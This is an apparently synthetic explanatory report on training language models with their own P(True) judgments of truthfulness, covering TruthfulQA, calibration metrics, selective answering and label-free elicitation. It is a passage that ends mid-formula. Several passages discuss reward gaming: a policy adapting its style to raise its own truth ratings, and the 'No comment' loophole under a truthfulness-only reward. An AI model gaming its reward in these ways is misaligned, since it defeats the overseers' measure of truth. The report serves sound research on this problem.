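# Using few-shot prompted language models to judge whether their own answers are truthful

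## The proposal and the background it needs

Self-grading for truthfulness trains a language model using its own judgments of whether its answers are true. One copy of the model, the policy, answers questions. A second copy, the judge, reads each question and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, written P(True). Training then makes answers with a high P(True) more common. A model counts as truthful here if it avoids false statements about the world, so replying "I don't know" is truthful.

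The approach is attractive because it avoids the cost of having people check the answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2021) described it in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long discussed AI safety. Greenblatt called the approach "extremely naive" and expected little from it. The reasons it might work and the reasons to doubt it both come from how language models learn.

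### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to minimize the average of −log p(next token | text so far) over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To get an answer, a user types a question and lets the model continue the text token by token. Most of the early work on this topic used GPT-3, a model of this kind that OpenAI released in 2020. Its largest version has 175 billion weights.

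That objective does not include truth. If most writing about a subject repeats a myth, the myth is the most likely continuation, and a model that produces it performs well on that objective.

A developer can adapt a pretrained model to a particular job, such as grading answers, by fine-tuning or few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the job. The developer gathers answers labelled true or false, often thousands of them, and updates the weights until the model predicts the labels. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The developer writes a few solved cases into the prompt (the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, marked false; the claim that Canberra is, marked true) and adds the new case at the end, unmarked. Because the model continues patterns, the most likely next word is a verdict. A prompt with an instruction but no solved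 cases is called zero-shot.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but it requires collecting labels. A prompt of half a dozen examples can do little more than indicate which of its existing concepts the model should use. Prompting a model to judge truth therefore works only if the model has learned a notion of "true" in pretraining that differs from "commonly said", and if the examples point to that notion.

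### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) named the problem and introduced its best-known test. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution, and distinguishes this from an error caused by lack of ability. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, because it had failed to learn the pattern of multiplication. A larger network or more training should reduce errors of this kind, but should make the model more likely to repeat myths, because it would imitate web text more closely, including its mistakes.

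As an example, they asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer, from 350 million weights, was that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The two middle models' answers were more informative but partly wrong or exaggerated, and one mentioned a million pieces. The largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

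The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, with a median length of nine words. The authors wrote every question themselves, aiming for ones that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Each question comes with a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source such as a Wikipedia page.

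A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false, whatever astrologers believe. An answer is truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" is therefore truthful, and so is a true remark that has nothing to do with the question. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would have a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore separately grade informativeness, meaning whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, and loosely compare the two measures to precision and recall. A reward based on truthfulness alone has the same loophole, which matters more there because training will push the model toward the easiest way to get a high score.

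The original results are out of date, but they explain why the test drew attention. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions. The human baseline was 94%, from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar in design to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

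The authors ran two checks to see whether the larger models' errors came from imitation or just from odd wording. First, they changed one to three words in a question so that it kept its form but became ordinary trivia, and every model family improved with size on these controls. Second, they paraphrased the questions, and the scores hardly changed. GPT-Neo/J's scores also fell with size, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. These results are decent evidence against a quirk of syntax, but the authors concede that subtler weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out.

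In another experiment that bears directly on self-grading, they gave the largest GPT-3 different prompts, including a "helpful" one and a "harmful" one. Greenblatt describes the harmful kind as showing the model questions answered in the manner of a conspiracy theorist. The choice of prompt significantly affected how often the answers were truthful, even though the weights were unchanged. So the network contains more than its most probable answer under one prompt reveals, and a judge's prompt might bring out something better than the policy's prompt does. But the share of answers that were both true and informative did not change significantly. The helpful prompt seems mostly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones rather than drawn out hidden knowledge.

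(A point of vocabulary: Lin and colleagues describe their tests as zero-shot even though their standard prompt contains several trivia questions with answers. They mean that no example from TruthfulQA itself appears in it. They suspected that a prompt with such examples would overstate how truthful a model is on real tasks, and the same suspicion hangs over any few-shot judge whose examples resemble the test questions.)

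### How often models guess now

Besides repeating popular misconceptions, models also give false answers when they lack a fact and guess instead of declining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with a benchmark of factual questions in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model scores 100% if it always guesses when it does not know, and 0% if it always declines.

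Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. At the start of November 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Other leading models guess far more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with lower accuracy but many fewer wrong answers.

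A year earlier, the top-scoring model showed little such restraint. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% in November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best net score of the 40 models tested. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. This is another example of the "No comment" loophole. The spread among the leading models is more useful for self-grading, because it shows that a model can answer more questions correctly than any rival and still answer wrongly when it should decline. A working judge would penalise those wrong answers.

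### Greenblatt's three steps

The proposal of October 2021 needs a pretrained model and a list of questions, and nothing else.

1. Ask the model the questions and collect its answers.
2. Ask a copy of the model, the judge, whether each answer is truthful.
3. Train the answering model so that the judge marks its answers truthful more often.

Greenblatt took the second step from TruthfulQA, which fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on human verdicts to grade answers automatically. His judge would also grade answers, but without fine-tuning, and its grades would be used to train a model, whereas TruthfulQA used its grader only to measure results. The post does not specify the wording of the judge's prompt. A few graded examples are the natural choice for a raw pretrained model, which is otherwise unlikely to follow a question with just "true" or "false".

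The third step trains the policy to maximise the average of P(True | q, a) over questions q and the policy's answers a. The facts affect this training only through the judge's scores. Suppose the policy sometimes answers the mirror question with broken glass and sometimes with bad luck. If the judge gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.3, training makes the broken glass answer more likely. If the judge has also learned the superstition in pretraining and the scores are reversed, training makes the bad luck answer more likely, and the average reward still rises.

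Greenblatt tentatively predicted "little improvement on truthfulness". He thought the model would probably adapt the style of its answers so that it rated them as more truthful, and he was unsure how much real improvement would accompany this. He also wondered whether any gain would be limited to the training questions. To test this, he suggested comparing how much the TruthfulQA score rises after training on TruthfulQA's own questions and after training on an unrelated set. A change of style alone would raise P(True) without a matching rise in accuracy against a trusted answer key, whereas if the gain did not generalise, accuracy would rise only on the training questions. The post ends with three possible extensions, one of which gives the judge passages from a source such as Wikipedia.

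The short discussion dealt mostly with the third step. Greenblatt had assumed that it would require reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. A commenter replied that fine-tuning the model on the answers the judge had accepted would be enough. Someone agreed in a second comment that more complex methods had no benefit, except perhaps for picking out the questions on which the model was most confused. Another option, preference training, takes pairs of answers with one marked as better and adjusts the weights to make that one more probable relative to the other. Participants also discussed applying the constraint while training a model from scratch. One expected that a small pool of questions would lead to overfitting. Another had heard of similar experiments that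 did help, but many were unpublished and the participant could not cite any.

Greenblatt planned some fast experiments and promised to post the results. A mirror of *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* stored in August 2026 has no link to results in the post or the comments, though they may exist elsewhere. The post is a proposal with a forecast, so evidence for or against the proposal has to come from other people's experiments.

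### Measuring a judge

The scheme uses no human labels in training, but checking whether it has worked requires some. Every measure of a judge compares its P(True) with gold labels, which are true/false labels from a trusted answer key. Four measures recur in this literature.

A judge is **calibrated** when its stated probabilities match how often the judged answers are correct. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 answers and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level.

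**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures the mismatch between P(True) and actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by P(True), finds the gap in each bin between the average P(True) and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If half the answers get a P(True) of 0.9 and 80% of those are correct, while the other half get 0.6 and 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

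**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If two correct answers get 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones get 0.6 and 0.2, the judge ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between P(True) and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. If P(True) is 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for an incorrect one.

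A judge can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a policy is right 60% of the time, a judge that gives every answer a P(True) of 0.6 has an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless as a source of reward because every answer gets the same score. A second judge that gives 0.02 to every correct answer and 0.01 to every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated. It would work very well for choosing the better of two answers, but a developer who kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 would have none to train on.

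## How a prompted model grades an answer

Greenblatt's second step requires a number for every answer, but a language model directly outputs probabilities for the next token. Researchers turn these into a grade by writing a prompt that a verdict would naturally complete, then checking the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

### One grading, step by step

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues set out the method that most later work follows, and coined the name P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Grading one answer with this method takes four steps.

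1. The policy answers a question. For the capital of Australia, it might answer Canberra.
2. The developer copies the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt. Below them come two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and an unfinished sentence, "The proposed answer is:".
3. The judge processes this prompt once and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer reads off the probabilities of A and B and ignores the rest.
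4. Dividing the probability of A by the sum of the two gives the grade:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the judge assigns log-probabilities of −0.36 to A and −1.20 to B. Then p(A) = e^−0.36 ≈ 0.698 and p(B) = e^−1.20 ≈ 0.301, so P(True) ≈ 0.698 / (0.698 + 0.301) ≈ 0.70.

The two options take up nearly all the probability here, so the division changes little. It matters more when other tokens take up a large share. With p(A) = 0.07 and p(B) = 0.03, the formula gives 0.70 again, even though 90% of the probability went to tokens that are not verdicts. Such a result suggests a problem with the prompt. Spelling variants cause a smaller problem, because "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space may be three different tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, dealt with this by adding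 up the probabilities of all the variants on each side before comparing the two totals.

The options are single letters because Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full. Different phrasings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", then split the probability even though both are right. Reading the probability of the letter also preserves more information than having the judge write a verdict, which would be the same for a P(True) of 0.51 as for 0.99.

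### The founding experiments

Kadavath and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, tested four pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. They began with answers people had written. They took the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option for each multiple-choice question in BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and asked the models whether each option was true. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when it gave probabilities near 0 and 1.

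They then had the models grade their own answers on five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in the last word of a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, math word problems (GSM8k) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval). They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

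Without examples from the task, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly sat close to 50%. The paper calls this condition zero-shot, but its histograms come from the first prompt tried, which contained six solved cases, three marked true and three false, on subjects such as US presidents and simple sums. In this report's terms, that is a few-shot prompt whose examples come from outside the test. The 52-billion-weight model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well, but almost every arithmetic answer, right or wrong, scored above 0.5.

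A prompt with 20 graded examples, taken at random from the same test, largely corrected the overall level of the judge's scores. Adding more examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. So the examples seem to teach the judge how often answers to this kind of question are right, more than how to recognise a right answer. For self-training, they therefore matter more to a developer who keeps every answer scored above 0.5 than to one who only ranks pairs of answers. The examples also require gold labels, which Greenblatt's scheme was supposed to avoid.

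Showing the judge other attempts helped too. The team sampled five answers to the same question, listed them all in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether one of them was correct. In their example, the judge is asked whether James Monroe was the third US president, and the ideas listed are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The list gives the judge other answers to compare and a rough idea of how often the model gives each one. This improved grading significantly on the three tasks with short answers. The gain was smaller for programs and worked solutions, where two correct attempts can look different.

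Combining twenty examples with the comparison samples gave the best Brier score on every task, but it wasn't the best by every measure. On programs and word problems, the generic prompt seemed to pick out correct answers better than the twenty examples did, possibly because answers on those tasks are long.

The result closest to Greenblatt's purpose is a filter. When the researchers kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, the share that were correct was substantially higher than among all answers, and the difference grew with model size. A developer who trained a model on the kept answers would therefore be training it on better material than its average output. (Some of the gain comes from dropping hard questions altogether, because a question whose answers all score low contributes nothing to the kept set.)

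These were pretrained models, and most models in use today have had further training. In a quick check, Kadavath and colleagues found that versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer, gave probabilities that were far too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The adjustment divides the log-odds, log(p(A)/p(B)), by 2.5, so a P(True) of 0.95 becomes about 0.76. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

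### Why a model's own answers are hard to grade

A wrong option picked at random from a test is often absurd, like Barack Obama as the first US president. The model's own wrong answers tend to be ones to which it assigns a high probability. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that these answers may lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. They add that a language model has no explicit way of telling its own text from someone else's.

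In one experiment, models of each size graded answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were easier for all the judges to classify, including the small ones. Larger models were better judges, and judging improved with size even when each model graded its own answers.

From that last result, the authors infer that verification improves faster than generation. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better as the models grew, even though a larger model makes fewer mistakes, and presumably subtler ones. If its ability to judge had only kept pace with its ability to answer, a larger model should have been no better than a small one at spotting its own errors. If this holds in general, it is good news for self-grading, because the judge would stay ahead of the policy it is training.

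The evidence only partly supports the claim that judging improves faster than answering. One piece of evidence is the growing gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on answers it scores above 0.5, but this gap can widen even if the model gets no better at judging. For example, a judge might accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of all answers are correct, about 17% of the accepted ones are correct, a gain of 12 points. If half of all answers are correct, 80% of the accepted ones are correct, a gain of 30 points. AUROC does not depend on the share of correct answers in this way, so its rise is better evidence. But that rise was measured on one family of models and five tasks, and judging and answering have no common scale on which to compare their rates of improvement.

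### Choosing among answers and declining to answer

A developer often has several answers to choose from, but grading them one at a time makes no use of this. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ways of using multiple answers in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They sampled four answers to each TruthfulQA question from Google's PaLM-2 Large, removed duplicates, and presented the rest to the model as a multiple-choice question.

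The probability of the chosen letter is a poor confidence score for three reasons. It changes with the order of the options, so Ren and colleagues shuffled them and averaged the results. When several options are true, the probability is split among them, so the score can be low even when the model can answer the question well. And when all the options are false, the model still has to pick one, so the researchers added "None of the above". Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models choose this option too rarely and lose accuracy when it replaces a real one. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by always selecting one of the real answers and using the probability of "None of the above" only as a warning that all of them might be false.

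Their hybrid method uses a multiple-choice question to select an answer and a separate yes-or-no question, like Kadavath's, to score it. It then subtracts the probability of "None of the above" from the score. For example, a score of 0.80 and a "None of the above" probability of 0.15 give a final score of 0.65.

On PaLM-2, the probability the model had given to the text of its answer was worse than useless as a confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.40. Averaging that probability over the answer's length brought it to 0.50, and the letter in the multiple-choice question reached 0.53. Adding "None of the above" raised this to 0.73, the plain yes-or-no question reached 0.74, and the hybrid with the warning 0.75. The share of chosen answers that were truthful rose from 48%, when the researchers picked the most probable text, to 58% or 59% with any of these forms of self-evaluation. (The truth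 labels came from TruthfulQA's fine-tuned grader, which matches human verdicts 90–95% of the time.)

By contrast, GPT-3's yes-or-no score had an AUROC of 0.48 and its hybrid score 0.52, both about as good as guessing. Yet letting it choose among its own answers raised the truthful share from 67% to 72%. A model can apparently pick the best of its answers to one question without being able to identify which questions it has answered well. A developer needs only the first ability to build preference pairs from answers to the same question.

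In selective answering, the developer ranks the chosen answers across all questions by confidence and replaces the lowest-ranked ones with "Sorry, I don't know". If the scores are informative, accuracy on the remaining questions rises as the model declines more of them. Ren and colleagues summarised this with the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions declined. The area was 34% when they scored answers by PaLM-2's text probabilities and 58% when they used the yes-or-no question. Selective answering makes a model more truthful without any training, though it answers fewer questions.

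### Grading a long answer claim by claim

A biography may contain thirty facts, most of them right. To give the whole text a single verdict, the judge must decide how much error is too much, and the verdict doesn't show where the errors are. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) graded each claim separately. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extracted the claims from a biography and rewrote each one as a question. The model under study, one of Meta's Llama models with 7 billion weights, then gave a P(True) for each claim as an answer to its question, and the average was the biography's grade. The model used only its own knowledge to judge the claims, but it relied on a stronger outside model to split up the text.

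Averaging the probabilities of individual claims can give a high score to an answer that probably contains a false one. A biography with nine claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 averages 0.82, but if the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.04. The second figure is the relevant one under TruthfulQA's rule that one false statement makes an answer untruthful. Adding ten trivial claims at 0.99 each also raises the average to about 0.91, even though the claim at 0.1 is still there.

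The accuracy of each claim's score also depends on how well the model judges answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on options from multiple-choice tests, with five examples in the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.80 on commonsense questions, 0.60 on MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects), 0.53 on medical exam questions and 0.51 on TruthfulQA. The model was also substantially overconfident. Averaging many grades reduces random errors, but it can't produce an accurate score when the grades are barely better than chance.

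### Confidence in words, and agreement between samples

The judge can also write its confidence as text, such as "85%" or "highly likely", which researchers call verbalised confidence. The model generates this text like any other, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. The method works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, which *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) gives as one reason for its popularity.

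Asking a model to state its confidence in words sometimes works much better than P(True). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for P(True) on three models answering questions about tables. For the Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.51 and confidence in words scored 0.81. A gap this large suggests that the model had useful information that the separate true-or-false question did not elicit.

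Self-consistency, or agreement between repeated samples, needs no judge. The developer asks the policy the same question many times and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. The methods above ask the model a new question about an answer it can see, whereas agreement measures only how concentrated the policy's answers are. If the policy always answers the mirror question with "seven years of bad luck", agreement is 100%, but a judge might still mark the answer false.

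Low agreement among a model's answers can also be misleading, because a question may have many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues measured the spread of a model's answers over 200 samples and used it to predict whether the model knew the answer. On programming problems, this prediction got worse as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on a larger scale, with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement predicted correctness in every condition, but weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA but no more accurate than the "mini" version. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the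 samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Ding also compared agreement with the other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for confidence stated in words and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three reliably. In 11 of the 50 cases, Ding could not extract the stated confidence from the replies. P(True) needs one extra pass per answer, while Ding's agreement scores took 50 samples per question.

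*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) covers a related case, in which models mark students' answers and estimate how reliable their marks are. Confidence stated in words had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on all three datasets, averaging 0.20 for smaller models and 0.14 for larger ones. Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated marks gave a 38% higher ECE and took five times as much compute.

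### P(True) on newer models

The most direct recent test is *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026). The paper tests P(True) and the methods of Ren and colleagues on five models, from GPT-4.1 down to Ministral 3, which has 3 billion parameters. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. The table gives the AUROC of P(True) for a single answer, with the model's accuracy in brackets. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams.

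| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (65%) | 0.62 (56%) | 0.64 (42%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 (60%) | 0.51 (60%) | 0.50 (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 (61%) | 0.66 (48%) | 0.67 (31%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 (48%) | 0.67 (38%) | 0.67 (19%) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (35%) | 0.65 (20%) |

Most of the scores lie between 0.62 and 0.73, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Smaller models answer less accurately, but their AUROC isn't lower, so Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model need not be highly capable to assess its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better at grading their own answers. Their four models belonged to one family, however, while Kapikiran and colleagues' five come from different families and were trained differently, which could hide an effect of size.

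GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only model to score at chance on all three tests, and the researchers don't explain why. With the same grading prompt, it reached 0.65 on TruthfulQA when it scored several sampled answers and the researchers kept the best. Its failure may therefore be due more to the single-answer setup than to a lack of knowledge.

The wording of the prompt also matters for truthfulness. Kapikiran and colleagues asked whether each answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so their P(True) is the probability that an answer meets all four criteria. A judge could reasonably reject an honest "I don't know" as uninformative, even though it is truthful.

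The method succeeds in the worked example, a question about which US state produces the most peaches. GPT-4.1 gave scores of 0.98 or 0.99 to three sampled answers that named California, the correct state, and 0.42 to one that named Georgia, the common wrong answer.

Other models did worse with misconceptions. Phalod had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge their choices. The best, Qwen2.5-7B, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the probability the model gave to its chosen option was a better guide to correctness, at 0.74, and required no second pass. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 0.36 on TruthfulQA, well below chance. It systematically rated wrong answers above right ones, so training on its grades would push the policy toward wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B,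 rewording the grading prompt as an audit raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.55 to 0.62. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning yet miss a fluent falsehood, but warns that the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

Including comparison samples in the prompt helped in 2022 but no longer brings a clear gain. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the samples lowered PaLM-2's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.69. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.75 and 0.81 without candidate answers in the prompt, and between 0.74 and 0.82 with them.

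### Judges that think before grading

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The standard P(True) prompt doesn't allow this, because the score comes from the probability of the next token. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model in Phalod's study, did no better than chance on either test (0.46 and 0.49).

Another problem with letting the judge think first is that once the chain of thought has reached "so the answer is correct", the token for "true" is nearly certain, however much doubt came before. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in models without reasoning, a score from token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than confidence stated in words. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in 4 of 7 cases. The paper's explanation is similar: the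 uncertainty is probably spread over the whole chain of thought instead of concentrated in one answer token. However, stated confidence followed the model's decision to commit to an answer more closely than it followed the answer's correctness.

The meaning of the estimate also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence given before thinking, which can only reflect how hard the question looks, from confidence given afterwards, which can take the chain of thought and the answer into account. P(True) is given afterwards. Confidence given before thinking would be the same for every answer to a question, so a developer could not use it to decide which answer to reward.

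It is hard to tell whether thinking makes a model's confidence more reliable, because thinking also makes its answers more accurate. If two models give every answer a confidence of 1.0, neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, yet the more accurate model gets the better ECE. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in three ways, including comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. When they compared small models with large ones and thinking modes with non-thinking ones, the corrections shrank many of the apparent advantages of the larger and thinking models. For P(True), the model with the better raw ECE kept its lead under all three corrections in only 30% of the comparisons.

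## Making the examples without human labels

A few-shot judge needs gold labels for its examples, but this matters little for ordinary trivia, because twenty labels take almost no work and the same prompt can be used to grade a million answers. Labels become a real problem when people cannot check the answers, or when the people writing the examples share a misconception about them. An example that marks a popular myth as true pushes the judge toward grading answers by whether they are commonly said rather than whether they are true.

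Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model, without any outside labels, to apply a concept it learned in pretraining. A human still has to write the sentence that the judge completes, such as "I think this claim is True/False", and so supplies the word "true". The labels on the examples can come from the model itself or even be chosen at random.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. Prompts with correctly labelled examples did much better than prompts without examples, so most of the benefit of examples did not depend on their labels being right.

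Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, using pretrained Llama 3.1 models as judges on three main datasets. In TruthfulQA the judge marks proposed answers as true or false, and in GSM8K it marks proposed solutions to math word problems. In Alpaca it sees two replies to a user's request and marks as true or false the claim that one is more helpful and harmless than the other. In the random prompts, half the examples were labelled true and half false, regardless of their content.

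With four such examples, accuracy rose above zero-shot by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca a single example with a random label came within a point of prompts with gold labels. The authors summarise results like these as the share of a gap recovered:

gap recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (gold labels − zero-shot)

On GSM8K, zero-shot accuracy was about 51%. Examples with random labels raised it to about 61% with four examples, after which adding more didn't help, while gold labels kept improving accuracy to about 68% with sixteen. Random labels therefore recovered roughly 59% of the gap between zero-shot and gold-label accuracy. Across the datasets, two examples with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap.

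Random labels can show a judge what the task looks like and which words count as a verdict, though they cannot teach it which answers are true. A pretrained model evidently needs this help with the format. Even removing a stray space from the end of the prompt raised accuracy, slightly for zero-shot prompts and by more for random few-shot prompts. Llama models tend to continue with a number after a space, because their vocabulary usually attaches the space to the front of the following word.

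Random examples can also make the judge worse. On a fourth dataset, which asks which of two blog posts a man wrote, the judge did significantly worse with random examples than with none. *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may happen because models treat the labels in a prompt as correct even when the labels contradict what the models learned in pretraining. In that paper's experiments, examples with random labels worked better than no examples, but examples with the model's own labels worked better still.

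### Feeding predictions back in

Bootstrapping uses the judge's verdicts from one round as the examples for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues ran it as follows.

1. The judge labels a random batch of answers zero-shot.
2. The developer draws eight of those answers, four that the judge called true and four that it called false, and puts them in a prompt.
3. With this prompt the judge labels a new batch.
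4. The new verdicts fill a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 examples.

If the judge is right 60% of the time in the first round, about 19 of the labels in a 32-example prompt will be right, compared with 16 from coin tosses. The improved prompt should then produce better labels for the next round. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of gold labels. Accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve much until the second round, and on Alpaca, random labels had left little room for improvement. On the blog posts, where random labels had done harm, one round was enough to match gold labels. Further rounds or longer prompts added a point or two at most.

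This loop never checks verdicts against the facts. If the judge calls a myth true in the first round, the myth can appear as a true example in the second. Keeping only the most confident verdicts might reduce these errors if confident verdicts are more often right. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the 64 most confident "true" verdicts and the 64 most confident "false" ones from each batch of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, because the judge's most confident zero-shot verdicts there were significantly more accurate than the rest. On GSM8K and Alpaca they were only slightly more accurate, and the filter made little difference. After two rounds, filtering was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three datasets.

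The developer can also use logic to correct the judge's verdicts. Two solutions to a math problem that end in different numbers cannot both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. For each math problem, the developer finds the solution that the judge rates most likely to be true. If the judge favours "true" over "false" for that solution, the developer marks it true, along with any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest false, so one confident verdict can correct several doubtful ones. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on zero-shot verdicts corrected this way almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels, but on TruthfulQA it did not.

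The method needs several candidate answers to each question. A developer making training examples can get as many as needed from the policy, but a judge that is later given only one answer can't use the method.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM evaluates labels as a set, searching for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another.

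Let D be a set of items x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on. The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

To compute one term, the developer puts all the other items and their labels into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern the model can pick up from the examples.

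The second part counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

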